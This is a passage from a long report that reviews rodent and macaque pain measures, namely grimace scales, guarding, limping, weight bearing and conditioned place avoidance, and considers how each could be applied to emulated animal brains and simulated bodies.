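Langford's team found no grimace 1, 7 or 14 days after two kinds of nerve injury in the leg, and for years the standard view was that such injuries don't produce one. *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents* repeats this view and adds that the grimace scale generally shows a response only when there is a lot of nociception. More recent results are more favourable to the scale.

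In *Evaluation of Spontaneous Pain in a Monosodium Iodoacetate-Induced Mouse Model of Osteoarthritis*, Alnoud, Rios and colleagues (2026) injected the knees of mice with a chemical that kills cartilage cells, and injected control mice with salt water. The mice with damaged knees had higher grimace scores on days 1, 3, 7 and 14, whether people or a program called PainFace scored the videos. Each group had only 8 to 10 mice, and two weeks is short for a chronic disease. The team did not check whether a painkiller would lower the scores, so the mice may have looked different because they were unwell rather than in pain.

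*The grimace scale reliably assesses chronic pain in a rodent model* followed animals for longer after an injury to the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face. Rats' median scores rose from 0.47 to 1.27 after 10 days in one group, and from 0.48 to 0.85 after 27 days in another. This is a large effect, but the injury was in the face itself, and damage there might change how a rat holds its whiskers or eyelids even if it is not in pain.

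The scale can evidently detect some pain that lasts for weeks, at least from a joint or the face. The evidence that it detects lasting pain from a damaged nerve in the leg is less clear. If an emulated mouse with that injury kept a relaxed face, it would match the living mice in Langford's study, so a researcher could not conclude that it was free of pain.

### Macaque faces

Research on primate faces often starts from the muscles. Psychologists developed the Facial Action Coding System for people. It lists action units, each of which is the visible effect of a facial muscle contraction. A coder records that the brow has lowered, for example, without deciding what the person feels. Chiavaccini and colleagues report that researchers have since made versions for several primates, including MaqFACS for rhesus macaques, and confirmed the muscle behind each movement by studying the animals' anatomy.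 These systems are convenient for emulation because each action unit corresponds to particular muscles and therefore to particular motor neurons.

Researchers have struggled to identify the action units that accompany pain. In an early study, rhesus macaques narrowed their eyes and tightened their lips after surgery, but *Challenges with Assessing and Treating Pain in Research Primates* notes that the changes were not statistically significant because the animals varied so much.

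Gris, Broche and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating subtle changes in facial expression to assess acute pain*, tried a more precise method on 14 female Japanese macaques that had abdominal surgery for other research. They marked 44 points, chosen to follow the facial muscles, on each of 1,074 photographs and used a computer to compare the shapes. The day after surgery, the most common changes were closed or squeezed eyelids and tense lips. Some animals had one eye more closed than the other. No animal showed these changes all the time.

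When Gris and colleagues pooled the animals' data, the signs of pain almost disappeared. The largest differences in face shape came from the animals' ordinary anatomy, and the software could match a photograph to the right macaque 91.9% of the time. They concluded that each animal needs its own baseline. An emulated macaque would need one too, so a researcher should compare its face with how it looked before the harmful stimulus, or with recordings of the animal whose brain it copies, rather than with an average macaque.

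In the largest of these studies, *Development and validation of a cynomolgus macaque grimace scale for acute pain*, Paterson, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) filmed 43 cynomolgus macaques before and after surgery to implant a transmitter. Their scale has four items: orbital tightening, brow lowering, cheek tightening and a hunched posture. Scores rose significantly at the first four time points after surgery.

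Twelve observers scored the images. The average intraclass correlation was 0.67 between observers, which Chiavaccini and colleagues class as moderate, and 0.79 when the same observer scored the images again, which they class as good. They point out that agreement between observers does not show that a face expresses a particular emotion. The scores correlated weakly with the macaques' other behaviour (0.22 to 0.35).

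All of these macaques received painkillers, since it would be unethical to operate without them. The researchers therefore had to assume that pain would return when a dose wore off, and looked for changes at those times. Macaques may also hide signs of pain when a person is watching, so both teams filmed them with nobody in the room. The evidence for a macaque pain face is weaker than for a mouse one, and would be a poor basis for deciding whether an emulated macaque is in pain.

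### What a simulated face would need

*How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2025) describes the path from an injury to a grimace. The signal travels up the spinal cord to the thalamus, which relays sensory signals deep in the brain, and then to the amygdala and the motor cortex. The motor cortex activates the facial nucleus, which signals the muscles through the facial nerve.

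This account doesn't easily explain why mice still grimaced after Langford's team damaged their amygdalas. The damage may have been incomplete, or there may be a second route. If a modeller built only the route through the amygdala, removing it would stop the grimace in the model but not in a living mouse.

The table lists what each item on the two scales would require beyond the facial nucleus.

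| Item | What the body model needs | Can a researcher read the command instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital tightening (both species) | Eyelids and the ring-shaped muscle that closes them | Yes |
| Ear position (mouse) | Flexible ears and the muscles that turn them | Yes |
| Whisker change (mouse) | Whiskers and the muscles at their base | Yes, but the same muscles move the whiskers during sniffing |
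| Nose and cheek bulge (mouse) | Soft tissue and skin that change shape as the muscles contract | Only roughly, because the bulge depends on the tissue |
| Brow lowering and cheek tightening (macaque) | Facial muscles attached to skin | Yes, if the muscles match known action units |
| Hunched posture (macaque) | A spine and trunk muscles | Not from the facial nucleus |

The best-known models lack most of these parts. The Fugaku cortex model has no facial nucleus and no face, and any expression on the primate model in Wang-Chen and Ramdya's table would be played back from a recording, as its limb movements are. It is unclear whether anyone has built a mouse or macaque face that a modelled facial nucleus can move, although models of the body below the neck are more advanced.

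### Reading the command for a grimace

If the emulated mouse has no face, a researcher could still use command readout. Different groups of neurons in the facial nucleus control different muscles, so the researcher could add up the firing of the neurons that close the eyelids. To turn that total into a score, someone would first have to film living mice while recording the electrical activity of the muscle that closes the eyelids, and work out how much activity corresponds to a score of 0, 1 or 2. The researcher would then apply the same conversion to the emulated mouse, averaging over several minutes so that a blink does not count as pain.

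An emulation also needs pain signals as input, and a brain-only emulation has no spinal cord to carry them from a knee. Pain signals from the teeth or whiskers enter the brainstem directly through the trigeminal nerve, so a face injury would be a better first test. The experimenter would have to drive the trigeminal fibres at rates recorded from an injured animal, and could compare the results with living animals, including the rats with trigeminal nerve injuries.

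In a brain-only emulation, the grimace test therefore works only by reading the motor commands sent to the facial muscles, and the emulation must include the brainstem and the regions above it that drive the facial nucleus. In an embodied emulation, the test works if someone adds a face to the simulated body.

### Photographs and rendered faces

A program like GrimACE might well misscore pictures of an emulated mouse's virtual face. Sturman and colleagues report that automated scoring transfers poorly even between real laboratories, because the cameras and boxes differ. They solved this by standardising the box, and their software works only with their hardware. Their network can also respond to features that are not part of the scale, such as stitches, wet fur or an implant. A computer-drawn mouse differs from a photographed one in its fur, skin and lighting all at once.

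The angle of an animal's head can make it harder for a program to recognize pain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PainSeeker* that most earlier programs learned from pictures of rodents facing the camera, and that real animals often turn away. They trained a new program on photographs of six rats at many angles, taken before and after fitting springs to their teeth. The program was right about 74% of the time. About 52% of the labelled photographs showed pain, so a program that always answered "pain" would have been right that often.

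A classifier could overestimate or underestimate pain in a rendered face. If the artist drew the mouse with slightly narrow eyes, it might be scored as in pain while at rest. If the graphics software cannot draw a bulging cheek, part of a real grimace would be invisible. The researcher should therefore test the classifier first, for example by moving the virtual face with muscle recordings from living mice whose scores are known. If the classifier scores those faces incorrectly, its scores for the emulated mouse are unreliable.

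Measuring a virtual face directly may be simpler than using pictures of it. The computer already stores the position of every point on the face, so a researcher can measure the gap between the eyelids and compare it with the gap in films of living mice.

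## Guarding, limping and wound licking in a simulated body

Animals in pain also change how they use the sore part of the body. An animal guards a paw when it holds the paw still or keeps it off the floor. Altered weight bearing means putting less load than usual on a limb, and gait change means walking with a different rhythm or foot placement, as in a limp. Wound-directed licking means licking or grooming the injured spot. All of these count as signs of ongoing pain, though limping only partly, because the floor presses on the sore paw at every step.

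An emulated animal needs legs, a trunk and a floor to stand on before it can guard an injury, limp or lick a wound. Several groups have built detailed bodies for simulated mice and rats, but these bodies have no pain sensors, and the networks that move them usually learned by copying the recorded movements of real animals.

### How researchers measure them

The simplest measure is static weight bearing. In *Chemogenetic Silencing of NaV1.8-Positive Sensory Neurons*, each mouse stood in a tube with a separate scale for each hind leg. The researchers took three readings of three seconds each and divided the total load on the injured leg by the total load on both. If a mouse put 5, 6 and 4 g on its injured leg and 9, 8 and 10 g on the other, its score would be 15/42, or 36%. An uninjured mouse should score about 50%.

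A mouse with two equally sore hind paws would also score 50%, because the scales don't measure the load on the front legs, which may be carrying the extra weight. Walkway systems avoid this problem. *Inflammation and nerve injury minimally affect mouse voluntary behaviors* (Sheahan, Siuda and colleagues, 2017) describes one called CatWalk, in which a mouse crosses a glass plate in the dark. Green light travels inside the glass and escapes only where a paw presses on it, so a camera can record the size of each print and its brightness, which is a proxy for pressure. The software also measures how long each paw spends on the glass (the stance phase) and in the air (the swing phase). If a healthy paw spends 0.15 seconds on the glass and 0.10 in the air, stance takes up 60% of the step. Soreness might reverse those times, which would cut stance to 40% even though the step still took 0.25 seconds.

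Researchers usually measure licking and guarding from video, by timing the licking and counting how often the animal lifts or shakes the paw.

### Do these behaviours track pain?

The best-known check on these measures was discouraging. Mogil, Graham and colleagues (2010), in *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)*, tied threads loosely around the sciatic nerve, the main nerve of the hind leg, and filmed the mice for an hour on days 1, 7, 14 and 28. The injured paws were tender in the von Frey test, but the mice typically spent only 50 to 100 seconds of the hour grooming and licking, and they lifted or shook a hind paw less than once every two hours. They did none of this more than mice that had a sham operation or no operation.

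The same group measured gait after a harsher injury, which cuts two of the sciatic nerve's three branches, in more than 120 mice from 22 inbred strains. Gait changed in every strain, but the change was greatest on day 1 and gait then partly recovered, while tenderness peaked on day 4 and stayed there. Strains with more tenderness did not limp more (the correlation was −0.28, which was not significant and in the wrong direction). Morphine, gabapentin and a numbing cream each brought the von Frey threshold back to at least its pre-injury level, but none changed the gait. Mogil and colleagues concluded that none of these behaviours measures nerve-injury pain in mice.

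The most likely explanation is that the mice limped because cutting the nerve had weakened the leg. Sheahan and colleagues also judged that the gait changes after this injury were probably motor problems. Evidence from a milder injury, compression of the sciatic nerve, is inconclusive. *Thermal hyperalgesia and dynamic weight bearing share similar recovery dynamics* reports that heat sensitivity and weight bearing recovered together after this injury, but a healing nerve would restore muscle function as well as relieve pain.

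The evidence is better for inflammation. Sheahan and colleagues injected both hind paws of mice with a substance that causes lasting inflammation, and the mice pressed less hard with those paws for three days. The paws stayed swollen for at least two weeks, so swelling alone can't explain the change. *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* lists morphine and several anti-inflammatory drugs that restored weight bearing in rats with inflammation. Li and colleagues point out that sedation alone is unlikely to make an animal walk normally, so a sedative is less likely to be mistaken for a painkiller when researchers measure gait.

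Researchers testing an emulated mouse for a protective limp should start with an inflamed paw rather than a cut nerve. An emulated mouse that has a cut nerve and doesn't lick its paw is behaving as living mice do.

### Bodies for mice and rats

*A Whole-Body Musculoskeletal Model of the Mouse* (Tata Ramalingasetty, Danner and colleagues, 2021) describes a 34 g model with 108 bones and 225 rotational joints. It has 42 muscles in each hind leg and 17 in each front leg. All are Hill-type muscles, a standard kind in which one element contracts and a spring beside it resists stretching. The force the contracting element can produce depends on the muscle's length and how fast it is shortening.

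The hind legs are the most reliable part of the model. Their muscles come from an earlier model with 39 muscle-tendon units, described in *Muscle moment arms and sensitivity analysis of a mouse hindlimb musculoskeletal model* (Charles, Cappellari and colleagues, 2016). *A Dynamic Simulation of Musculoskeletal Function in the Mouse Hindlimb* used that kind of leg to simulate trotting. For the front legs, Tata Ramalingasetty and colleagues had to take muscle attachment points from an atlas of a mouse embryo. They left out the muscles that attach to the spine and shoulder blades because nobody had published the measurements. The bones are rigid, and the model has no skin.

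The most widely used rat body has 38 torque motors that twist the joints directly, instead of muscles. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* reports that the body's 67 bones follow average measurements from seven Long-Evans rats. The version in *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has force and touch sensors on the four paws and the skull.

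Torque motors are easier to build than muscles, but they lose some information about guarding. The torque that a muscle applies to a joint is its force multiplied by its moment arm, which is how much the muscle's length changes as the joint turns. If a mouse braces a sore ankle by tensing two opposing muscles, each pulling with 0.4 newtons on a moment arm of 1 millimetre, the torques are +0.4 and −0.4 newton-millimetres, which add up to zero. The sum is also zero when both muscles are slack. In a model with muscles, the muscle forces differ between a braced ankle and a relaxed one, but the output of a torque motor would be zero in both cases.

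Some models include only a front leg. The one in *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) has nine muscles and can turn in three directions at the shoulder and one at the elbow. The paper compares the simulated activity of the biceps and triceps with recordings from living mice. A command readout needs this kind of check. An earlier forelimb in *Experimental and Computational Study on Motor Control and Recovery After Stroke* could only bend and straighten.

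The table shows which of the behaviours each body could express if a suitable nervous system controlled it.

| Behaviour | Whole-body mouse | Virtual rat | Mouse front leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a hind paw | Yes, both lifting and bracing | Lifting only | No |
| Altered weight bearing | Partly, because it lacks the muscles that shift the trunk | Yes, and its paw sensors can measure the load | No, because the shoulder is fixed in place |
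| Limping | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| Wound licking | No, because it can't curl its spine and has no tongue | The movement only | No |

To save computing time, Zhang and colleagues calculate contact only between the virtual rat's extremities and the floor, so one part of its body can't touch another. But their training data include grooming, and the virtual rat copies those movements. Someone scoring a video might therefore count several seconds of licking although the mouth never touched the paw. The rat would also get no touch signal from the licked skin, so licking could not soothe the paw by closing the "gate" in the spinal cord.

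### Bodies for primates

There are fewer models of primates. *Musculoskeletal simulation of limb movement biomechanics in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) cites an anatomically based whole-body model of a Japanese macaque and a model of a primate arm that converts hand positions into joint angles, torques and muscle forces. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) cites a whole-body model of a marmoset built for training controllers.

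An arm model could show an emulated macaque reaching less far or more slowly with a sore hand, but not limping or shifting its weight. A whole-body model could in principle show both, but a researcher would also need recordings of living macaques walking and sitting with the same injury, made with nobody in the room, as in the studies of macaque faces.

The most active work in 2026 simulates human bodies. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) describes muscle-driven simulation as a mature basis for generating realistic human walking, which researchers use to study ageing and abnormal gaits. Wang-Chen and Ramdya list a 2022 human model that links mechanical impairments to particular abnormal gaits. Such work shows that a simulated body can walk badly for purely mechanical reasons.

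### What an injury would be

A simulated paw has no tissue to inflame, so the modeller has to decide what "injured" means. One option is to change the mechanics. In the whole-body mouse, each joint moves freely within a set range, and beyond that range a virtual spring and damper push back. If the ankle goes past its limit θ_max, the resisting torque is

torque = k(θ − θ_max) + cω

where θ is the ankle's angle, ω is how fast it is turning, and k and c set the strength of the spring and the damper. Lowering θ_max makes the ankle stiff, as swelling or scar tissue might. The mouse would then walk differently even if it had no nociceptors.

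The other option is to add a pain signal. A simple rule for a nociceptor in the sole of the paw is

firing rate = b + g × (F − F₀), or just b if F is below F₀

where F is the load on the paw, F₀ is the load at which the nociceptor starts to respond, g is its sensitivity and b is its firing rate at rest. Inflammation lowers F₀ and raises b. The 34 g model mouse, standing evenly, would carry about 8.6 g on each paw. Suppose that F₀ is 20 g in a healthy paw and that b is zero, so the nociceptor is silent. In an inflamed paw, suppose that F₀ falls to 5 g, b rises to 1 pulse per second and g is 2 pulses per second for each gram. The nociceptor now fires at 1 + 2 × 3.6, or 8.2 pulses per second. If the mouse shifts its weight until the paw carries 5 g, the rate drops to 1.

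These numbers are invented, but they show why b matters. If a modeller connects the nociceptors only to the paw's contact sensor, b is zero, and the signal stops as soon as the paw leaves the floor. The mouse might limp, but no signal from the paw would make it keep the paw raised or lick it. A contact sensor alone can therefore produce only an evoked response. To test for ongoing pain, the modeller has to add firing that continues without contact, preferably at rates recorded from inflamed paws.

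A real inflamed paw is often both stiff and painful. The modeller may need to include both to reproduce a living mouse's gait, but should be able to turn each one off separately.

### A mouse with one sore hind paw

Suppose a researcher sees an emulated mouse, with a simulated body, spinal cord and brain, limping on its left hind leg. The limp could be mechanical, like that of a person in a stiff boot, or it could protect the paw by keeping weight off it. The two might look identical on the walkway.

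Because the emulation is a computer model, the researcher can save its state before the injury and run several copies from there. The table shows what should happen in each copy. In the last row, a controller that learned to imitate lame mice replaces the emulation.

| What causes the limp | After silencing the nociceptors | After restoring the ankle's normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff ankle, no pain signal | Still limps | Walks normally |
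| Pain signal, normal ankle | Walks normally | Not applicable, and still limps |
| Both | Limps less | Limps less |
| Controller copied from lame mice | No nociceptors to silence, and still limps | Not applicable, and still limps |

Researchers can do something like the first test on living animals. The numbing cream in Mogil's experiment blocked signals from the skin, but the mice still walked abnormally. *Chemogenetic Silencing of NaV1.8-Positive Sensory Neurons* used an engineered receptor to switch off many of the neurons that carry pain signals, and reports that this reversed pain from nerve injury and bone cancer. The second test is easier in a simulation because nobody can instantly loosen a living mouse's stiff ankle.

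The results would match the table less clearly if a copy ran for a long time before the test. A stiff ankle can strain the joint, so a limp that began as mechanical may become painful if the model includes nociceptors inside the joint. If the model has plasticity, the mouse might also keep limping out of habit after the pain signal has stopped. Running the tests soon after the injury reduces both problems.

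A protective limp would show that pain signals affect how the emulation walks, but not that the emulation feels pain. The spinal cord alone might cause part of the limp, since a weak withdrawal reflex at every step could shorten the time the sore paw spends on the floor. Guarding while the mouse sits still is harder to explain as a series of reflexes, though a steady signal from an inflamed paw could also sustain a reflex.

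### Limps copied from recordings

The controllers in the MIMIC family learn to move by imitation. In the 2025 version, one program converts video of a living animal into joint angles. A second program then trains an artificial neural network to drive the simulated body along the same path. At each moment the network earns a reward for matching the recorded position of the body, the angles of the joints and the positions of the paws, and loses some of it for using too much energy. Each matching term has the form

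reward = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the recording and σ sets how strict the comparison is. Suppose the recorded rat was lame and held its left hind paw 10 mm above the floor, and that σ is also 10 mm. A network that copies the lifted paw exactly earns 1 for that paw. A network that puts the paw down normally is off by 10 mm and earns exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Training will therefore favour the limp. The formula contains no term for injury, and the simulated paw can be perfectly healthy.

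*Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) cites KinTwin, a system that learns from video to reproduce both able-bodied and impaired human movement. If a patient limps because of a painful knee, the copy will limp too, even though it has no painful knee. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the copy is a simulation rather than an emulation.

The copied limp may also persist when the animal does something new. Zhang and colleagues froze the part of their network that controls movement and trained a second network to steer it towards new goals. The combined system ran at no more than about 0.6 metres per second, because the rats in the recordings rarely ran faster, while a network trained from scratch reached 2.0. If the recorded rats had all been lame, the virtual rat would probably have limped in every new task. An observer might mistake this consistent limp for a lasting injury.

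Reading the motor commands would not help, because many combinations of torques or muscle forces can produce the same movement, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their network's commands are not necessarily the ones the animal used. The copied movements are also imprecise. The typical error was about 7 mm, so a paw that a living rat held slightly off the floor could end up resting on it in the simulation.

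Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, found that activity in a network controlling a simulated rat's body predicted the structure of neural activity in real rats. (In an *Author Correction* (2025), they reported a bug in how they had processed the recordings and reanalysed the data.) The finding is evidence that the network controls a rat's body in a similar way to the brain, but it isn't evidence about pain, because the network had no nociceptors and no reason to protect a paw.

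A programmer could give the network a reason to limp by subtracting reward whenever a simulated nociceptor fires. The network might then learn to limp without seeing a lame animal, and with enough training on injuries to both sides, it could limp on whichever side was injured. That would be a real response to the simulated injury. But the programmer, rather than the animal's biology, would have made the signal something to avoid, so the limp would provide no evidence about how a mouse's own nervous system responds.

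### Without a body

A brain-only emulation can't limp, even with nociceptors added, because the circuits that coordinate the legs are largely in the spinal cord. If someone adds a cord, guarding at rest can be detected from the motor commands. A steady signal to the muscles that lift one hind paw would be good evidence that the emulation is trying to hold it up. Limping is harder to detect this way, because each step depends on feedback from the moving leg. Weight bearing can't be measured, because it is a force between the paws and the floor, and the emulation has neither.

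## Learned avoidance of a painful place, in real and virtual rooms

An animal limps or guards a paw while the paw is sore. It can also learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, and keep avoiding it long after the pain has gone. Navratilova, Xie and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of reward from pain relief* (2013) that most animal tests measure the sensory side of pain and neglect how unpleasant it is. Learned avoidance is one of the main ways to study that unpleasantness. The animal has to recognise a place and remember what happened there, so the test can't work on a nervous system that never changes.

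### How the avoidance test works

Researchers call the test conditioned place avoidance, or conditioned place aversion. They use a box with two or three rooms that look and feel different, and a typical version has three steps:

1. At baseline, a rat wanders freely through the box while the experimenter records how long it spends in each room.
2. During conditioning, the experimenter injects formalin into the rat's paw and shuts the rat in one room. In a separate session, the rat spends the same amount of time in another room without formalin.
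3. In the test, the rat wanders freely again. Nobody injects anything, and the experimenter records the times as before.

The avoidance score is the time a rat spent in the formalin room at baseline minus its time there in the test. In *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, rats whose surgery had left their brains undamaged spent an average of 304.9 seconds in the formalin room at baseline and 183.7 seconds in the test, a score of 121.2 seconds. Rats that received only salt water went from 313.1 to 285.9 seconds, a score of 27.2, which was not significant. Times drift a little even when nothing painful has happened, so a score means little unless it is compared with a control group's.

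The test can also compare harmful stimuli that produce nearly the same reflex. *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion* describes a short version in which a laser heats a rat's hind paw at a different strength in each room. Rats pulled the paw away faster from the stronger heat, but they pulled it away every time at both the low and the high painful setting, so counting withdrawals alone would have shown no difference. The study found that rats with chronic pain became more averse to harmful stimuli elsewhere on the body, too.

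*“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reports that timolol, a beta blocker, and clonidine, a painkiller, suppressed place aversion at doses that did not reduce the animals' immediate reactions to the injury. The drugs may have made the pain less unpleasant or harder to remember.

### Preference for a room where the pain eased

The same box can reveal ongoing pain. A rat in pain should find relief rewarding and come to prefer the room where it felt that relief. A painkiller that does not appeal to healthy rats should therefore attract only rats in pain.

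*Spinal TRPA1 Contributes to the Mechanical Hypersensitivity Effect Induced by Netrin-1* gives a full protocol. One room had a rough floor and the other a smooth one, and the walls had either black triangles or bars. Once the rats were used to the box, the researchers recorded how long each rat spent in each room during a 15-minute (900-second) baseline. On each of the next two days, every rat received salt water in the morning and spent half an hour in one room. Four hours later, it received clonidine, injected around the spinal cord, and spent half an hour in the other room. The researchers excluded any rat that had spent more than 720 seconds of the baseline in either room. A rat that already spends 800 seconds in the clonidine room can add at most 100, however much the drug helps.

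A preference score instead subtracts baseline time from test time, so an increase is positive. Suppose an injured rat spends 380 seconds in the clonidine room at baseline and 510 in the test, for a score of +130, while an uninjured rat spends 390 and then 400, for a score of +10. Because both rats received the same drug in the same room, the 120-second difference between their scores is the evidence of ongoing pain.

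King, Vera-Portocarrero and colleagues (2009) found in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain* that clonidine and ω-conotoxin, a cone-snail toxin that blocks calcium channels, each produced a preference for the chamber paired with the drug in rats with a nerve injury but not in uninjured rats. Adenosine reversed the injured rats' oversensitivity to touch but produced no preference. The simplest explanation is that adenosine relieved the oversensitivity but not the ongoing pain, although an unpleasant effect of the drug may have cancelled out the relief. So if an emulated rat's von Frey threshold returned to normal, a researcher could not conclude that its ongoing pain had gone.

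Qu, King and colleagues (2011) used the same principle to show that cutting a nerve leaves rats in an unpleasant state driven by the damaged nerve. In contrast, the mice in Mogil's study did not lick or lift the paw more than usual after a nerve injury. Rats and mice may differ, but the place test may also detect pain that posture and movement do not reveal.

The test doesn't always detect ongoing pain. In *Cingulate Alpha-2A Adrenoceptors Mediate the Effects of Clonidine on Spontaneous Pain*, ten mice received clonidine 14 days after a nerve injury. Their withdrawal thresholds rose, but they showed no preference for the room paired with clonidine. The mice may have had no ongoing pain by then, the injected dose may not have relieved it, or ten mice may have been too few. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one.

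### The cingulate experiment

Most earlier tests in this report depend on the spinal cord and brainstem. Learned avoidance of formalin also depends on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the front of the brain.

In *The affective component of pain in rodents*, Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) combined the formalin test with the place test in male Long Evans rats. They used ibotenic acid to destroy neurons in either the front or the rear of the anterior cingulate cortex, injected 2.5% formalin into a hind paw, and recorded the rats' immediate reactions and later avoidance of the room. Only damage to the front part reduced avoidance, and neither kind of damage changed the immediate reactions.

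Other studies have repeated the result. In the electro-acupuncture study, rats with cingulate damage spent 315.8 seconds in the formalin room at baseline and 364.9 in the test, a score of −49.1. The margin of error was about 63 seconds, so the rats showed no clear preference or aversion. *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC* used mice and a different irritant, and found that the damage removed the avoidance (P = 0.0011 against undamaged mice) but did not change the withdrawal threshold (P = 0.99). *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* measured withdrawal from heat and pressure as well as formalin avoidance in mice, and also concluded that the region handles the unpleasantness of pain.

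The usual interpretation is that the damaged animals still detect the injury but mind it less. However, a rat that minds the pain but can't learn which room it happened in would get the same score. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* provides some evidence against a general learning problem, because animals with cingulate damage could still learn to avoid a place where they had received a foot shock.

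But the rats with cingulate damage still learned to avoid the shock, which complicates the usual interpretation. If the cingulate cortex were needed for all unpleasantness, these rats should have had no reason to avoid it. Either rats can learn to avoid a shock without finding it unpleasant, or they can find it unpleasant without this region. The region may matter mainly for lasting pain, since formalin hurts for up to an hour and a shock is over almost at once. The same paper cites an experiment by Vaccarino and Melzack in which numbing a bundle of fibres in this area reduced pain from formalin but not from shock.

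In Langford's grimace experiment, mice with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex grimaced as before. If grimacing and avoidance both measured how bad pain feels, damage to the same region should affect both. Perhaps they depend on different parts of the unpleasantness, or one depends on it less than researchers think.

An emulation would make these experiments much easier to run. A researcher could silence the front of the modelled cingulate cortex in one copy and leave it intact in another, then give both the same formalin injury and the same shock. If the model is faithful, the silenced copy should react normally to the formalin and still avoid the shock, but fail to avoid the room where it received the formalin.

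### What the test needs

An emulated animal needs four things before a place test can give a meaningful result:

- Rooms that the animal can tell apart. The differences must reach the emulation through its modelled senses. If a room differs only in floor texture and the virtual paws have no sense of touch, the two rooms are the same room.
- Movement between the rooms. The animal must be able to approach and leave, and its surroundings must change as it does so.
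- A teaching signal, which tells the parts of the brain that learn that something bad has happened. Johansen and Fields report in *Glutamatergic activation of anterior cingulate cortex produces an aversive teaching signal* (2004) that exciting the cingulate cortex produces one.
- Plasticity, so that the teaching signal leaves a lasting trace.

The place preference test also needs an ongoing source of pain, such as modelled nerve fibres that keep firing after an injury. Instead of giving a drug, a researcher could silence those fibres whenever the emulated rat is in one of the rooms during conditioning, and later check whether the rat prefers that room.

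As with the limping controllers, we would learn little about the animal's biology from avoidance if a programmer had simply lowered the value of any room where a nociceptor fires.

### Why fixed connections always give zero

A small calculation shows why plasticity is essential. Suppose a box has two rooms, A and B, and each has a value to the animal, V_A and V_B, which starts at zero. The share of time the animal spends in room A is

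share in A = 1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

With both values at zero, the animal spends 450 seconds of a 900-second session in each room. When it is hurt in room A, V_A falls by η × P, where P is the strength of the pain signal and η is how readily the connections change. If η is 0.1 and P is 10, V_A falls to −1 and the animal's share of time in room A drops to 27%, or 242 seconds. The avoidance score is 450 − 242, or 208 seconds.

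An emulation with fixed connections cannot learn to avoid a room where it was hurt, so its avoidance score would be zero however much pain it felt. A zero score is therefore not evidence that it felt nothing. The whole-brain fly model by Shiu and colleagues has fixed connections, so it could not learn to avoid a place even if someone activated the model's versions of the neurons that carry punishment signals in a living fly.

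A fixed network could look as if it had learned if the harmful stimulus is still on during the test. Fuchs, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, review tests that measure escape from a stimulus as well as avoidance of it. An emulated animal that walks faster when its feet are hot will spend more time in the cool room, even if it remembers nothing. Researchers should turn the heat off before testing an emulation.

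The second is an old memory. If a mouse learned to fear a striped room before its brain was mapped, and the map captured the changed connections, the emulation might avoid striped rooms from its first moment. That would be strong evidence that the map was accurate, but the avoidance would come from the original mouse's experience, and the emulation could still be unable to learn anything new.

Plasticity is difficult to add to a model because it involves several processes. Cao, Gao and colleagues (2009) found that formalin activates an enzyme called ERK in the cingulate cortex, and that this activation plays a crucial part in the negative emotion associated with pain. *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial for the persistence of hippocampal LTP and spatial memory* concludes that mice need a different family of enzymes, atypical PKC, for spatial memory to persist.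 In that study, mice on a slowly rotating platform had to keep out of a 60-degree sector where they received a mild foot shock. An emulated animal with a plasticity rule whose effects fade within an hour might learn normally during conditioning but not avoid the place the next day.

A modeller also has to decide which connections should change with learning. *DELTA*, which introduces a method for tracking protein replacement at connections across the whole brain, found that the changes from learning are localised. Giving every connection the same learning rule would therefore probably not reproduce the animal's memory.

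A more practical problem is that the clonidine protocol takes several days. If an emulation runs at a tenth of the speed of a living brain, five days of the protocol would take 50 days to compute. Skipping the nights would save time, but might also skip the period when the brain makes the memory last.

### Living mice in virtual corridors

An emulated animal would have to take the test in a virtual room, and a brain may not be able to learn to fear a place that doesn't exist. Experiments on living mice in which only the room is simulated are relevant to this question.

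In a virtual room, a mouse runs on a treadmill in front of screens, and the picture moves as it runs. The experimenter keeps the mouse's head still so that a microscope can record its brain cells. In *A thalamic-hippocampal CA1 signal for contextual fear memory suppression, extinction, and discrimination* (2023), Ratigan, Krishnan and colleagues trained thirsty mice to run along a virtual corridor for water, then showed them two new corridors without water. Twenty of the mice received six one-second shocks to the tail in one of the new corridors.

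The next day, these mice froze, a normal sign of fear, for 32.7 percentage points more of their time in the corridor where they had received the shocks than they had before the shocks. In the other corridor, freezing rose by 8.7 points, which was not significant. Freezing did not change in seven mice that received no shocks. The shocked mice froze at all points along the corridor, so they had learned to fear the whole place rather than one landmark. By the third day without shocks, they froze about equally in both corridors.

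*A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality* (Krishnan, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, found a smaller effect. The researchers shocked 27 mice in a new corridor and compared how they moved there with how they moved in the corridor they had trained in. The mice froze for 23.5% of the time in the shock corridor and 17.5% in the familiar one. The difference in running was larger. They took 41 seconds to finish their first lap of the shock corridor and 15 seconds in the familiar one. Some hesitated or moved backwards.

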